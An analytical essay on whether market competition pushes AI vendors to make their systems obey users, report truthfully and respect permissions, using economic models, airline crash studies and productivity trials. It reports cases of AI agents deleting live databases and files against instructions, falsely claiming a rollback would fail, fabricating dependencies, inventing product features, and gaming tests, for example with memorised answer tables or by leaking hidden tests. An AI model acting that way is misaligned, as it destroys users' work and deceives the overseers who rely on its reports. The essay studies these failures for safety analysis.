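# When Buyer Choice Makes AI Systems Behave Well, and When It Does Not

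## The claim that buyers will select for well-behaved AI

Most people and companies that use artificial intelligence buy it from someone else, either as access to a model or as an application that another company has built on one, and they can switch if it disappoints them. Some writers on AI safety conclude that companies selling AI have a commercial reason to make it behave well, even if no one requires them to, because customers will abandon a system that ignores instructions, makes up results or breaks things. If these writers are right, ordinary business will achieve much of what is needed to make AI safe.

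Well-behaved AI here means a system that does what its user intended, reports truthfully what it did, and stays within the permissions its user gave it. This standard is modest because it does not address whether the user's aims are good. The vendor is the company that sells the model or product, and the adopter is the person or organisation that chooses and pays for it. Market discipline is the pressure on a vendor to keep its product well behaved because misbehaviour loses it sales.

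Buyers can select for good behaviour in two ways. A vendor that is losing customers, or fears it will, may improve its product. If it doesn't, its customers may move to a rival whose product behaves better. Either way, better-behaved systems end up in use, even if the vendor doesn't care about safety for its own sake. But a vendor can only improve its product if its engineers can work out what went wrong and fix it, and customers can only move if a better rival exists. Selection also acts only on what customers react to. If they are quicker to resent a nuisance than to find a hidden error, products will become less annoying sooner than they become more honest.

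### One deleted file

The claim that buyers will select for well-behaved AI depends on a sequence of events that can stop at any step. Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant to tidy up a project folder, and the assistant deletes a file she still needs. The next time she runs the program it crashes, and she finds the deletion in the log and concludes that the assistant did it. She then cancels her subscription, or stays and complains where other programmers will read it. The vendor loses her fee, or perhaps the fees of some who read the complaint. If this happens often enough, the vendor decides that the assistant must ask before it deletes anything, and ships the change.

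In at least one public case, a customer reported an AI agent's bad behavior and the vendor announced changes. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) describes how Jason Lemkin, who founded a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out an agent from the company Replit. (An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running commands, as well as producing text.) Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the live system. The agent deleted the live database anyway, including records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It also reported that a rollback would not work, but Lemkin then recovered the data by hand. The agent had gone against its instructions, given a false report and overstepped its permissions. After Lemkin posted about it on X, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied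 there that this was unacceptable and announced an automatic separation between development and production databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent could only plan.

Nolan reported no loss of revenue. Lemkin at first condemned the product, asking on X how anyone could use it in production if it ignored orders and deleted databases, but he later told Nolan that he saw good steps on a long journey. Masad seems to have acted on the prospect of lost sales, which is cheaper for everyone than waiting for the losses. The changes he listed also concern the agent's surroundings more than the agent itself, and they limit the damage a disobedient agent can do. Customers may not care about this difference, but it matters to the question of whether buyers are selecting for systems that do as their users ask.

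A similar accident in September 2026 had a different outcome. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a developer who told Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, to copy his files, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten of eleven repair jobs went well. In the last, the assistant had to clear out a test environment containing 614 Windows "junctions", which look like folders but point to locations elsewhere on the disk. It followed them and deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes, along with the stored history that could have restored them. The failure was clear, and the assistant itself reported it. Yet most of the roughly 1,400 responses to the developer's Reddit post blamed him for keeping no remote backup. That criticism was fair, but if customers blame a failure on the victim's carelessness, the vendor faces little pressure, even though the assistant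 did exactly what it had been told not to do.

### What the loop depends on

Buyer choice reliably makes AI systems behave well only under four conditions. Customers must be able to see failures and quickly attribute them to a vendor. Vendor and customer must deal with each other repeatedly. The damage from any single incident must be limited. And the people who evaluate the output must be able to judge it.

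Attribution means finding out which component, and so which company, caused a failure. It is harder than the story of the deleted file suggests, because few customers deal with a bare model. Most use a model through a deployment stack, which includes the host that runs the model, the system prompt (standing instructions that the application sends with each request), the tools the model can operate, the application itself, and the adopter's own settings. Different companies may supply different layers. On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the application was Cursor, the model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the deletion took a single call to the cloud provider Railway. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, had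 added project rules of his own. HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database* quotes his view that these rules and Cursor's system prompt failed simultaneously. It is unclear which company he should leave. Crane blamed the whole industry for connecting agents to live systems faster than it builds safeguards, and that complaint gives buyers no reason to switch from one vendor to another.

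Repeated dealings matter because a vendor has a selfish reason to take care over today's job only if it expects to profit from later ones. A vendor that will never deal with the buyer again, or that is about to go out of business, has much less to lose by doing the job badly.

Market discipline depends on damage being limited, because buyers can react to a failure only after someone has suffered it. That is a tolerable way to learn about deleted files. PocketOS lost an estimated three months of data in nine seconds, and car rental firms that had never chosen Cursor or Claude could not find records for customers who had come to pick up their cars. A much worse incident could ruin the adopter, leaving it unable to respond by withholding future purchases.

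Economists classify goods by when buyers can judge their quality. Buyers can assess a search good, such as clothes or office stationery, before they buy it. They can assess an experience good, such as a restaurant meal or a haircut, only by using it. Car repairs and legal advice are usually credence goods, which buyers cannot assess even afterwards without more expense or effort than it is worth. The distinction between search and experience goods goes back to the economist Philip Nelson, and most economists now treat the three types as points along a continuum. A single AI product can have attributes of several types. Buyers of a coding assistant can check its price beforehand and learn by using it whether its code runs, but most cannot tell whether the code contains a security hole that nobody will exploit for two years. Market discipline should be strongest for the first two types of attribute,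 and the claim that buyers will select for well-behaved AI is weakest where the work people give to AI shifts towards the third.

### Who holds the claim, and in what form

Matthew Barnett has argued, on the Effective Altruism Forum, that market forces and regulation will shape the values of future AI systems more than the personal values of the people who build them. He wrote that companies generally give customers what they want, and that those that do not generally lose out to those that do. He saw this already happening with GPT-4 and expects it to continue. He rejects the view that customers shape today's products but that the values of the first "general" AI will depend almost solely on the intentions of the team that builds it. He conceded that economies of scale in AI may leave only a few firms, which weakens competition, and that a government might take over AI development altogether.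 More importantly, he assumes that the technical problem of alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intend) is already solved. His argument is therefore about whose wishes a controllable system will serve, and it does not show that customers will make vendors solve alignment.

Some vendors make this claim about themselves. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, saw "synergies" between safety research and sales because businesses pay for trust and reliability. Amodei limited the claim to business customers. He said companies that sell to consumers tend to end up selling advertising, which rewards addictive products. Some evidence supported him: a manager at Salesforce said that its clients in finance and health care had pushed it towards Anthropic because they thought the model was more secure. But Kahn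 also attributed much of Anthropic's success to its models being better at coding, and it is hard to say how much of the growth came from good behaviour rather than capability. Anthropic's models also did the deleting in both of the 2026 accidents described above.

In his 2023 essay "Want to win the AGI race? Solve alignment", Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the main obstacle for a company with a very powerful system may well be showing that the system is under control. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work.) He thought that nobody would let a company deploy a system with a 10% chance of destroying humanity, and that alignment would be enormously valuable commercially even if this barrier mattered in only half of possible futures. But much of the pressure he had in mind comes from governments, the press, company boards and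 public alarm, and only some of it from customers. His essay also contains the main difficulty with relying on customers alone. Present methods depend on human supervision, he wrote, and people will not be able to supervise a system that hands them 100,000 lines of code too complicated to follow. A developer cannot prevent bad behaviour it cannot detect, and customers, who know less than the developer, can hardly punish it.

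One commenter on the essay objected more sharply that commercial incentives push a company to make its system *appear* to do what users want, but the system may not actually do it, or may stop doing it as it grows more capable. The commenter expected the market to correct embarrassing failures like those of Bing Chat, the Microsoft chatbot whose odd behaviour made the front page of the *New York Times* in 2023, but to do little about a system that deceives its evaluators. If companies fix only what hurts sales, everyone could end up believing that the problem is solved.

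Two AI safety researchers, Andrew Critch and Paul Christiano, debated much the same question in 2021, under a post that Critch published on 31 March. Critch held that the largest technology companies would try hard to make their systems do what they want because of how the economy works, so additional researchers would do more good studying how many companies and their systems bargain and govern themselves together. Christiano disagreed, partly because few people were working on alignment, fields grow slowly, and fast progress might leave no time to start late. He also doubted that the incentive was sufficient. In Critch's own story of how things go wrong, the systems seem to do a good job, keep the board happy and pass the best audits that people can follow, and Christiano thought that for many purposes customers would be reasonably content with such systems. If so, commercial pressure could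 be strong and still stop short of the level of alignment that safety requires. Critch and Christiano agreed that companies will try to align their systems, but disagreed about whether market feedback would show companies when they had not yet succeeded.

A short post on LessWrong, a discussion forum much used by AI safety researchers, separates three ideas often grouped as "alignment by default" and gives each a rough probability. Its author gave about 15% to ordinary training techniques being enough, about 30% to ordinary market incentives being enough where techniques are not, and about 20% to familiar government tools such as liability law and audits closing the remaining gap. The other 35% or so went to the world needing something more unusual. The figures add up to 100%, so they are most naturally read as shares of the whole, which puts about 45% on AI turning out aligned without any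 government action. One reader asked why customer preference would lead to techniques that researchers' own wish to stay alive would not. Another disputed that markets reward harmless products, saying that regulation does.

History partly supports that last reader. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor list steamboats, mining and meatpacking among the industries that raced to the bottom on safety until regulators stepped in. They also think safety has been a commercial advantage in self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo outlasted the more aggressive Cruise. But Cruise fell behind largely because it lost its licence, so passengers choosing another car were at most part of the reason.

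On a harsher view, competition can select against good behaviour because buyers reward persuasiveness or early release instead. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious one, and companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) adds that a model tuned to win sales, votes or attention may learn to mislead, and that the public usually bears the harm.

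### Two formal versions

Economists and computer scientists have recently tried to prove parts of the claim. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) model a user choosing among several AI vendors, none of whom shares her goals. They assume that some weighted mixture of the vendors' goals is close to hers (formally, that her utility function lies approximately in the convex hull of theirs). For example, a doctor might consult several medical models, each biased towards the drugs of the company that sponsors it. If every relevant drug company sponsors a model, the biases cancel and the average of the models' goals matches the doctor's.

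In one of the games Collina and colleagues study, each vendor fixes how its model will converse, and the user tests all the models and then deals only with the one that serves her best. They prove that in equilibrium she does about as well as she would with a perfectly aligned model. Suppose every vendor served her badly. Because her goals are a mixture of theirs, at least one vendor would also be better off with the outcome an aligned model would produce. That vendor could gain by making its model behave like the aligned one and winning her business, so serving her badly cannot be an equilibrium. The result is a good statement of the optimists' case, but it depends on demanding assumptions. The user has to measure correctly how well each model serves her, the models must not change after she has tested them, and the vendors' biases must pull in different directions.

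Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, looks at vendors at two levels of the deployment stack. One provider sells a model to several competing firms, for instance travel agencies that put it in a customer chatbot. The provider and then the firms each decide how much to spend on safety training. A firm's cost for each unit it sells is

c = a + b / N^β

where N is the effective amount of safety data behind its model, b is how much accidents cost it when training falls short, β is how easily the model learns, and a is the cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model. More data means fewer accidents and lower costs. Since each firm also gains when its rivals' costs are higher than its own, the firms generally spend more on safety than would maximise the profits of their industry as a whole. Here competition does what the optimists expect of it.

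Tsoy assumes that customers blame the travel agency for a bad answer, so the provider profits from a safer model only through the access fee it negotiates with each firm. Because the fee gives it only part of the benefit, the provider may spend too little on safety, even though its training improves the model for every firm at once. Tsoy's analysis covers lower-impact errors, such as toxic replies or unqualified advice, but not catastrophic risks.

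## How the prospect of future sales makes a vendor careful

In Tsoy's model, a firm that skimps on safety training immediately bears the cost of the resulting accidents. Many failures of an AI product have no immediate cost to the vendor. If the assistant does its work badly, the customer has already paid for the month, and the vendor has saved money by skimping. The prospect of next month's payment may deter the vendor from doing this. In the 1970s and early 1980s, economists worked out when that prospect is enough.

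### Good products that nobody can recognise

In *The Market for "Lemons"*, Akerlof (1970) described what happens when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't, with used cars as his example. Suppose quality varies evenly between 0 and 2, each owner values her car at exactly its quality, and buyers value any car at one and a half times its quality. Every car should change hands. But buyers cannot tell the cars apart, so all of them sell at one price. At a price of 1, only owners of cars worth less than 1 will sell. The average car on offer then has a quality of 0.5, which a buyer values at 0.75, so nobody pays 1. If the price drops to 0.75, owners of cars worth more than 0.75 withdraw too, and buyers again value the average car at less than the price. This repeats at every lower price, so no cars are sold.

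Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) apply this to AI in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*. They argue that buyers cannot tell a carefully built system from a careless one with the same marketing, so buyers discount everyone's claims, and a firm that pays for safety teams and testing cannot charge more to cover them. They are arguing for independent certification more than measuring the market. The survey they cite covers investors rather than buyers. Of 56 people working in venture capital, 73% thought that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were more likely to succeed financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

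Most AI customers return to the same vendor, unlike the car buyers in Akerlof's model, who buy only once. Akerlof noted that brand names let a buyer retaliate by buying less from the same firm in future. His sellers also cannot change the quality of the cars they own, whereas an AI vendor decides every month how much care to take, and that decision depends on how much the lost sales would hurt it.

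### Why losing every customer may not be enough

In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) assume that no court enforces promises about quality, that sellers care only about money, and that buyers share what they learn with one another at no cost. A seller who cheats one customer therefore loses every customer in the next period.

The prospect of future sales does not always keep sellers honest. Perfect competition pushes the price down to the cost of production, so an honest seller earns only a normal return on future sales, and losing them costs it nothing. Sellers keep their promises only if the price stays far enough above cost that the profits on future sales outweigh the one-off gain from cheating. Klein and Leffler compare this price premium to "protection money" that consumers pay to get what they were promised.

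Rivals cannot undercut the premium, because buyers who understand the situation distrust a vendor that charges too little to have a reason to stay honest. Rivals compete instead by spending on things that lose their value if the firm loses its reputation, such as advertising, and that spending works like collateral. An expensive training run may serve partly the same purpose for an AI company, since a model is worth much less to the company if nobody will buy from it.

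Klein and Leffler list several conditions under which the arrangement fails. If buyers can't tell who made a bad product, the lost sales fall on the whole industry. If everyone knows when a firm will close, it has no reason to be honest in its last period, so buyers stop trusting it in the period before, and by the same reasoning in every earlier period. An uncertain closing date does less harm. The premium also fails if a firm that cheats can expand very cheaply. At an interest rate of 5%, it works as long as cheating doesn't multiply the firm's output by more than about 20. Their extreme case is money, which governments usually supply because it costs almost nothing to print. Software is also cheap to copy, but AI needs computing hardware for every extra customer, so it is probably closer to ordinary goods than to banknotes.

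Carl Shapiro worked out how large the premium must be, in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980), a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, which he later published as *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (1983). His price for a product of quality q is

p = c(q) + r × (c(q) − c(q₀))

where c(q) is the cost of making it, q₀ is the lowest quality that anyone may sell, and r is the interest rate over the time between one sale and the next. The last bracket is what a cheat saves by supplying the worst permitted product at the price of a good one. Honest sellers don't get rich from the premium, because a newcomer must first sell good products at the price of poor ones until buyers believe in it, and the premium repays that loss.

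When the law sets a higher minimum quality, a vendor saves less by cheating, so buyers of good products pay a smaller premium to keep vendors honest.

Shapiro showed that long gaps between purchases and flaws that are slow to appear, among other things, act like a higher interest rate. If flaws come to light after ten periods instead of one, the premium must be roughly ten times as large. If buyers fail to observe the true quality with probability γ, the effective interest rate rises from r to r / (1 − γ), so buyers who miss it nine times in ten must also pay ten times the premium. In *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation* (1982), he argued more generally that sellers benefit from good work only after a delay, so reputation can only be an imperfect incentive.

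### The condition in numbers

The same reasoning applies to an AI vendor with a single customer. Let m be what the vendor earns from her each month after paying for careful work, and k what the care costs. Let d be the discount factor, the value today of a dollar that the vendor expects next month. If the vendor is careless in a given month, it loses her with probability

L = f × n × a × s

Here f is the chance that careless work fails, n the chance she notices the failure, a the chance she traces it to this vendor, and s the chance she then leaves. We assume for now that careful work never fails, so a careful vendor keeps her for good, and she is worth m + dm + d²m + … = m / (1 − d).

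Suppose the vendor skimps for one month and then goes back to being careful. It earns m + k this month, and it still has her next month with probability 1 − L. Care pays if

m / (1 − d) ≥ m + k + d × (1 − L) × m / (1 − d)

Taking m from both sides leaves d × m / (1 − d) on the left. Moving the last term across then gives

k ≤ m × d × L / (1 − d)

The right-hand side is the chance of losing the buyer multiplied by what her future payments are worth today. A vendor that plans to skimp forever faces the same condition. The condition is also Shapiro's formula in different notation, with L in place of 1 − γ.

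Let m be $20 and d be 0.9, so that the customer's future payments are worth $180 today. Suppose a coding assistant's careless work fails half the time, usually by producing a program that crashes. She notices 80% of the failures, correctly blames the vendor for 90% of those, and leaves after half of those. L is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.18, so the vendor will pay up to $32.40 a month for care. An assistant that writes market reports fails just as often when its vendor is careless, but its errors are hard to spot in the text. She notices 30% of them, traces 30% of those to the right company, and leaves after 20% of those. L is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.009, so this vendor will pay up to $1.62 a month, one-twentieth as much as the first.

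Because the factors multiply, one factor near zero removes almost all of the incentive. If the coding assistant's customer could trace only 1% of the failures she noticed, its vendor would pay no more than 36 cents. Even if she noticed every failure and left after every one she traced, the limit would be only 90 cents. When several factors are low, raising just one of them also does little. If the reader of the market reports caught every error, the limit would rise only to $5.40.

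The coding vendor's limit also depends on the margin, m, and the discount factor, d. A price war that cut m to $2 would lower the limit to $3.24. A vendor that expected to be out of business soon, with d at 0.5, would pay no more than $3.60. Growth can make a vendor more or less careful. Klein and Leffler found that a firm expecting more customers later needs a smaller premium to stay honest, but that a steady flow of newcomers who haven't heard about past failures makes cheating more profitable.

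Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, simulated price competition in a freelance market where language models bid for work or sat out a round to improve their skills. A fixed rule allocated jobs by weighing each agent's price against its public reputation. When the agents could see the previous round's winning prices, they undercut one another and trained less. They also trained less for a flat fee than when their pay depended on the quality of their work, even though good work raised their reputation either way. The model with the largest market share, 15%, bid on average only 55% of the client's budget for the jobs it won and trained in fewer than 3% of rounds. Its reputation was still among the highest, so its clients may have been satisfied. Choosing how much skill to acquire is only loosely like a company choosing how much care to take, and real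 clients might weigh price and reputation quite differently.

### When careful vendors fail too

Every current AI model makes mistakes, however careful its maker, so the assumption that careful work never fails has to go. Let g be the failure rate of careful work, and G = g × n × a × s the monthly chance that a careful vendor loses its customer anyway. The condition becomes

k ≤ d × (L − G) × m / (1 − d × (1 − G))

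Only the difference between L and G now gives the vendor a reason to take care, because that is all care can change. The customer is also worth less to the vendor, since she may leave anyway. If care cuts the coding assistant's failure rate from 50% to 10%, the vendor will pay up to about $19.60 a month for it, compared with $32.40 before. If care can only cut the rate to 40%, the vendor will pay up to about $2.80. That is less than a tenth of the original $32.40, even though the customer is just as alert and leaves just as readily as before.

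Market pressure is strongest on failures that vendors already know how to prevent and weakest on those that are hard to prevent, where a careful vendor's product looks much like a careless one's. A customer may need many jobs to tell a 40% failure rate from a 50% one.

In *Reputation and Product Quality*, Rogerson (1983) models buyers who judge quality imperfectly even after using the product, an assumption he had already explored in his thesis, *Legal Remedies and Reputation as Solutions to Moral Hazard in Contracting* (1981). Better firms still end up with more customers, because fewer of their customers leave dissatisfied and word of mouth brings in more new ones. The formula above leaves out new arrivals, so it understates what a careful vendor gains when its rivals' customers look for something better. That gain disappears if the rivals' products fail in the same way.

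### What the model leaves out

These arguments concern the vendor's incentive, not the AI's aims. A company may have every reason to want an assistant that leaves the original files alone and still sell one that deletes them. In Shapiro's model the seller chooses a quality and produces it at a known cost, whereas an AI vendor chooses a budget and learns afterwards what quality it got. Where nobody knows how to reduce some kind of misbehaviour, g equals f, and the formula implies that the vendor will spend nothing on care, because no available care would work. The vendor would still profit from discovering a method, but that doesn't guarantee it will find one.

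Under the formula, a vendor also has no reason to prefer fewer failures to less noticeable ones. Halving n reduces L as much as halving f does, and it may be cheaper. A vendor can make failures less noticeable without anyone intending it. If it keeps whichever changes reduce cancellations, some of those changes may work by making errors harder to see.

The vendor's possible loss is also limited to its future profits, so any harm beyond that amount gives it no further reason to be careful.

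### What airlines lose after a crash

Airlines are a good test of whether customers punish failure. A fatal crash is public, investigators can usually find the cause, and on many routes passengers can choose another carrier. Insurance covers most of the airline's direct costs from a crash, so much of the remaining cost is lost future business.

Researchers have mostly used event studies, in which they compare a company's share price around the time of a crash with the price predicted from the rest of the market, and treat the gap as investors' estimate of the profits the company will lose. Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, did this and also estimated how far demand for an airline's flights fell below expectation after an accident. They found little or no drop in demand after crashes that happened before the United States deregulated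 its airlines, and weak signs of a drop after more recent ones. Share prices fell by a statistically significant amount, but the loss was small compared with the total cost of an accident to society. Moses and Savage, in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety*, report that the airline's shares lost an average of $4.5 million in value, while the temporary loss of demand was worth about 15% of one month's revenue, or about $40 million for an average-sized jet airline. The loss in share value may be smaller partly because revenue is not profit.

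Regulation (1987), a policy magazine, described an event study that separated crashes caused by pilot error from the rest. After pilot-error crashes, the airline's shares lost an average of 2.4% of their value, or $7.3 million per crash. After other crashes, share prices did not react. Those crashes also killed people and destroyed aircraft, so investors were probably reacting to what a pilot-error crash revealed about the airline rather than to the cost of the crash.

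Aircraft manufacturers lose market value when a crash appears to be their fault. Chalk (1987), in *Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety*, found that a manufacturer lost an average of $21.3 million in value after a fatal crash that raised doubts about the aircraft's structural integrity. He tried to separate the effects of regulation and lawsuits from those of the market, and concluded that regulation and lawsuits could not account for the whole loss. Scheraga and Ornstein, in *Market forces and airline safety*, also found large movements in airline shares after accidents, but they attributed these to investors treating the shares as short-term holdings and concluded that the movements give airlines no direct motive to operate more safely.

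In the formula, airlines have n close to 1 and often a high a, yet the pressure from passengers looks weak. This may be partly because crashes are too rare for passengers to learn much from them about which airline is more careful. Regulators also hold every airline to a high minimum standard, so passengers gain little by switching. Customers of AI products encounter failures far more often, which should make it easier to compare vendors, provided that they can recognise the failures.

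## Whether the buyer can tell good work from bad

In the formula for a vendor's incentive to take care, n is the chance that the customer notices a failure. She can notice one in two ways. Something may happen that she can't overlook, such as a program crashing. Or she may examine work that looks finished and find the mistake herself. If e is the chance that a failure causes an event she sees, v the share of the remaining work that she checks, and h the chance that a check finds the error, then

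n = e + (1 − e) × v × h

The coding assistant's customer noticed 80% of failures. She would reach that figure if 75% of failures were as obvious as a crash, and she checked half of the rest and caught 40% of the failures she checked. Checking would then account for only 5 of the 80 percentage points. A customer whose product fails without such obvious signs has to rely on checking.

### Which failures cause an event

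A program that crashes is an experience good, since the buyer discovers the fault by using it. A spreadsheet with a slightly wrong total is harder to judge, because the buyer will learn of the error only if she compares the total with something else. A research summary that misdescribes one of its forty sources reads as smoothly as an accurate one, and a buyer who wanted to avoid reading the sources is unlikely to find the mistake.

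For a client with no legal training, a legal memo is close to a pure credence good. If the memo cites an invented court case, a judge or the opposing lawyer may notice. If it omits a case that would have won the dispute, the client learns only that she lost, which can happen even with a good memo.

An agent can also prevent the error that would have exposed its failure. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) describes an agent whose work passed its tests only because it had created a replacement for a dependency (separate software that a program needs to run). Without the replacement, the tests would presumably have failed, and the user would have known that something was missing.

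### What it costs to check

Suppose a lawyer needs five hours to research and write a memo, and an AI system drafts one in a few minutes. To check the draft properly, she must read every case it cites and search for any it missed, which takes four hours. She needs 20 memos a month. If she checks them all, she spends 80 hours and saves only 20 of the 100 hours she would have spent writing them. If she checks two, she spends 8 hours and saves 92. She is paying for the system to save her time, so she will probably check only some of them.

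If nothing else exposes the errors, a buyer can't notice a larger share of the faulty memos than the share of all memos she checks. If she checks one memo in ten and catches 80% of the errors in those, she notices 8% of the faulty memos. In the earlier example, the customer for market reports noticed 30% of failures, and her vendor would pay up to $1.62 a month for care. If that customer noticed only 8%, the vendor would pay up to about 43 cents.

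Sampling works better than this when failures are frequent. If half the memos are faulty, her two checks give her a 64% chance of finding a bad one in the first month, and she can cancel without finding them all. But if one memo in 1,000 contains an error serious enough to lose a case, she will find one only about every 42 years, even if her checks are perfect.

Software companies already put a lot of effort into checking code. Chen and Stratton's *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026) studied 718 firms between 2021 and March 2026, comparing early adopters of AI coding tools with firms that adopted them later or not at all. After firms adopted coding agents, their developers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests (batches of code for colleagues to review). But completed tasks and projects did not rise by a statistically significant amount, and the estimates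 rule out an increase of more than 12%. Chen and Stratton attribute much of the gap to code review. According to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*, the share of pull requests in which reviewers demanded changes nearly doubled. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* reports that the average review took 10.48 days, up from 7.03.

Reviewers at these firms find faults, so n is well above zero for professional software. But the time they spend reviewing offsets much of what the agents save. A company can get more of the promised savings by reviewing less thoroughly, but it will then notice fewer failures.

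Even an unreliable signal may restrain a seller if the penalty for bad reports is large enough. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, simulated an online marketplace where language models wrote the product listings. Under competitive pressure, the models invented product features in 63–80% of listings, depending on the model, despite an instruction to be honest. The platform could not verify the features and saw only complaints, some of which satisfied customers had made by mistake. Yang and colleagues designed a penalty that lowers a seller's reputation only for complaints above the normal level of mistaken ones. The models invented far fewer features when they also received a short reminder, after their reputation fell, to reconsider what might have lost them sales.

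The penalty depends on some misled buyers finding out and complaining. It is also harsher on sellers with good reputations, because Yang and colleagues assume that buyers check those sellers less closely. They did not measure this, but it is plausible for AI products too. A lawyer who found nothing wrong in an AI system's last fifty memos will probably check fewer of the next fifty.

### Developers who misjudged their own speed

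Users can misjudge a tool's effect even on something as simple as how long their work takes. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) describe a randomised trial run that year by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Sixteen experienced software developers listed real tasks from large open-source projects, which they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly assigned each of 246 tasks to either allow or forbid AI tools. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the leading models at the time.

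Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. Outside experts were further off. Economists predicted a 39% saving and machine-learning researchers predicted 38%.

The developers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest, with or without AI, but they misjudged how much difference AI made, perhaps because nobody did the same task both ways. They had also seen many faults, accepting fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spending 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. So a user can notice many failures and still overrate a product, even one that doesn't flatter her.

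Users sometimes underestimate how much a tool helps them. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) contrasts METR's trial with a trial of GitHub Copilot, an earlier coding assistant. Developers using Copilot finished a standard, self-contained exercise 56% faster but estimated the gain at about 35%.

The slowdown probably no longer holds. For a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) recruited 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. These figures probably understate the benefit, because some developers refused to take part if they had to work without AI, and 30–50% of those surveyed had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without it. METR thinks AI probably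 did speed developers up by early 2026, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, estimated speedups of 5% to 25% depending on the context, using some values deliberately chosen to be on the high side.

People's own estimates are much higher. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR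 (2026) also gave little weight to Anthropic's survey of its staff when reviewing a risk report from the company, partly because it is hard to get calibrated answers to such questions.

Some evidence from inside Anthropic does suggest large gains. The company says its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output, but he assumed that the new code was as good as the old, and others at METR disagreed with him. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a later and deeper METR investigation concluded that AI capabilities at the company were advancing at roughly twice their earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, probably mostly because AI was doing some of the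 research.

Developers who feel faster today may therefore be right, but their feeling is weak evidence that they are. It still affects what they buy. A developer who won't work without a tool won't cancel her subscription, whether or not the tool helps as much as she thinks.

### Passing the tests without doing the work

Buyers of software can check every version of a program in minutes by running automated tests, so v can be close to 1. But code can pass its tests without doing what the buyer wanted. Researchers call this reward hacking, or scoring well on a measure without doing the work it is supposed to track.

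*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures the difference between coding agents' results on tests they can see and on hidden tests. It contains 30 programming tasks, from a small tool for reading data files to an entire operating-system kernel. Each task comes with a written specification and visible tests that check one feature at a time. The hidden tests combine the same features, as a real user would. For a database, the visible tests might check joining two tables and grouping the results separately, while a hidden test would require both in a single query. The specification requires everything the hidden tests check, so a sound program should pass both sets.

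The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but many of their programs failed the hidden ones. Claude Code's pass rate was 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones. The largest gap was 21 points for tasks whose reference solution was under 10,000 lines long, and 100 points for tasks over 25,000 lines, where a program passed every visible test and failed every hidden one. Task length explained only part of the variation, and some short tasks also gave the agents trouble.

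Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but it includes honest failures to make features work together. Other cases are hard to excuse. One agent that had to build a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run, produced a 2,900-line table of memorised answers to the visible tests. A buyer who ran only those tests would mistake both kinds of failure for success.

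A buyer can protect herself by keeping some tests secret from the agent. She would have to know how the finished program should behave and spend time writing the tests, but she could then reuse them on every version and on rival products.

Specialists also struggle to separate real success from gaming. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. When METR (2026) tried to estimate this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbade. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

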